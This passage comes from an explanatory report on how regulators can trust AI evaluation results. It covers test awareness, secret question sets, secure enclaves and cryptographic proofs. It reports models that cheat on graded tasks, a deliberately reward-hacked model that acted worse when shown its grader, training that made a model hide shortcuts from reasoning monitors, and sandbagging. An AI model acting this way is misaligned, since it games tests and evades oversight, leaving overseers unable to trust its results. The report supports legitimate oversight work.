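Both studies are a good reason to check the public version of an AI model on dates the developer doesn't know in advance. The satellite is harder to copy. The nearest equivalent would be a random sample of the model's ordinary work, with users' private details removed. A regulator could compare this sample with the model's behaviour in tests.

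### Models that recognise tests

AI models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to do so. They learn from enormous amounts of text and many artificial exercises, and some remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Developers call this test awareness or evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The International AI Safety Report said in February 2026 that models distinguishing between tests and real use had become more common. In October the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, noted from Google's own documents that awareness was "much higher" in that model than before, with mixed evidence about how much it affected the results.

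Such rates are difficult to compare. In the tests described in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, another AI model decides whether the tested model knew it was in a test. Results may differ between graders, and a grader that reads only the written reasoning can't count cases where the model noticed the test but didn't mention it. A measured rate of 13% could therefore be too low.

A model that recognises a test also doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, and if it does, it may behave worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on exercises that rewarded cheating. This model, which the researchers called Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked in graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers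 told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. It was more dangerous in the test than outside it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were cleaner in the test than on the road.

An official therefore can't correct a good result from a test-aware model by subtracting a fixed amount for pretence. The best available check is to compare the model's behaviour in more and less realistic tests. If the behaviour stays the same, awareness matters less, though even the most realistic test may not be realistic enough.

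### What the written reasoning leaves out

A high score can also mislead, because models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. In a December 2026 comparison by Gray Swan, a security company, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and models from several other developers cheated 10% of the time or more.

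Inspectors can look for such shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, where models often discuss them openly, but training can make this evidence less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

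An inspector who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming much rarer, when they were becoming more common. If the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often.

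Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so an admission in a transcript is worth investigating, though the absence of one proves much less. Britain's AI Security Institute also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Officials should therefore ask developers whether any training put pressure on the reasoning.

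### Tests run by the regulator

Regulators have several ways to make test results more trustworthy, but most of them solve only part of the problem.

| Remedy | Chance | Weak elicitation | Wrong model | Test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator tests a sample | Smaller if officials repeat many tests | Depends on the officials' own skill | Solved if they can check the weights | Remains |
| Secret questions | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains, though the developer can't train on the answers |
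| Secure hardware | Remains | Remains | Solved for the test itself | Remains |
| Cryptographic proof | Officials can prevent reruns, but one score is still uncertain | Remains | Solved for the version in the proof | Remains |

A regulator that repeats several of a developer's tests can learn more from the combined results than from any single one. Suppose officials repeat 20 tests, each with 100 new tasks. A 6-point gap on one test means little, because the standard error is about 5.7 points. But if the officials' scores are 6 points higher on average across all 20, chance is a very poor explanation, because the standard error of the average gap is only 5.7 / √20, or about 1.3 points. The officials still have to find out whether the developer chose its lowest runs or just tried less hard to get high scores, which the transcripts and settings could show.

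Running the test also lets officials see how much the safeguards affect the score. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, recommends that the European Commission get access to a model both with and without its safeguards. Uuk also cites METR's evaluation of o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (deliberate underperformance). METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. A regulator with more access could investigate further, but could not tell from access alone whether the model was holding back.

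CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. CAICT keeps most of its other published findings anonymous, so outsiders can't compare them with what the developers reported. For the 2026 round, companies registered their models for tests in June and July, so they knew roughly when they would be tested, as American counties knew when the air monitors would run.

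### Secret questions

If a developer has never seen the questions, it can't train a model on the answers, even by accident. A secret set of questions therefore helps officials tell skill from memory. OpenAI's newly written set of 20 software flaws served the same purpose for Astra.

Writing good questions takes experts a long time, so secret sets tend to be small, and small sets give imprecise results. With 20 questions in each run and a true score of 20%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two runs is about 25 percentage points. The secret questions may also be harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had memorised the public answers. Officials can compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to a model that finished training before either set existed.

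The questions also become less secret as they are used. If officials send them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them, unless it is required to switch off its logs. Even a model that has never seen a question can recognise that the question is probably part of a test.

### Tests on secure hardware

Secure hardware can keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the regulator. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. In the scheme that Schnabl and colleagues built, the developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test software. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the questions and the software.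 Users can later check that they are talking to the model that was tested.

This shows which model took which test. It also makes it harder for a developer to run an official test repeatedly and publish only the best result, because each run in the enclave should leave an entry in the log. The developer could still practise elsewhere on similar questions.

The prototype used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in a compressed form because the enclave had too little memory for the original. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs such models. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost as little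 as five times the normal price, but they note that a larger model may not fit on a single secure GPU.

The compressed model's score of 51.4% was about 15 points below Meta's. The enclave could certify that the model got this score on those prompts, but not that the test had brought out the model's full ability. Users must also trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false certificate less likely, but would give thieves more places to steal the model or the questions from.

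### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker. The developer commits to its weights by publishing a short code that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs the model and generates a mathematical proof that those weights produced the stated output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights.

For a long time these proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, assuming 803 seconds for each new token. More recent systems prove a whole answer at once, which avoids much repeated work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the reported computing requirements, including those of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system that proves how well a model does on inputs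 an auditor chose.

| System | Model size | Reported time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through a 2,048-token text |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 1 minute for 86 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations it covers on a 512-token text |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens |

These systems ran on different hardware with different levels of security, so the figures are only roughly comparable. At Attestable's speed, a 2,000-token answer would take 38 seconds.

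A safety test can involve much more text than that. If each of 100 tasks produced a transcript of a million tokens, the proofs would take about 22 days on one GPU at 53 tokens a second. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 700 GPU-days, or around $50,000 at $3 an hour. The true cost could be considerably higher, because long transcripts take more work per token and such a model would not fit on one GPU. But a frontier developer could afford even several times that amount.

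Faster methods check less of a model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals only those along chosen paths through the model. Committing took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the proof is larger and the guarantee is weaker. A regulator could use this check routinely and demand a full proof when something looked wrong.

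Proofs can also limit a developer's ability to rerun a test and report only the best score. If the regulator supplied the random numbers that determine the model's word choices, and the proof covered them, each set of questions would have only one valid result. The score would still be a single sample, with the usual standard error of about 4 points on 100 tasks.

The model in the proof may differ slightly from the one on sale. Xia and colleagues explain that the systems they measured first convert a model's numbers into a simpler format, because the proofs can't handle the usual one efficiently. A regulator would have to check that the conversion left the model's dangerous abilities intact. A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't cover the websites, software tools and graders involved in a long test. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, such a proof could have confirmed that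 they produced every word of their output without revealing that the test environment was open to the internet.
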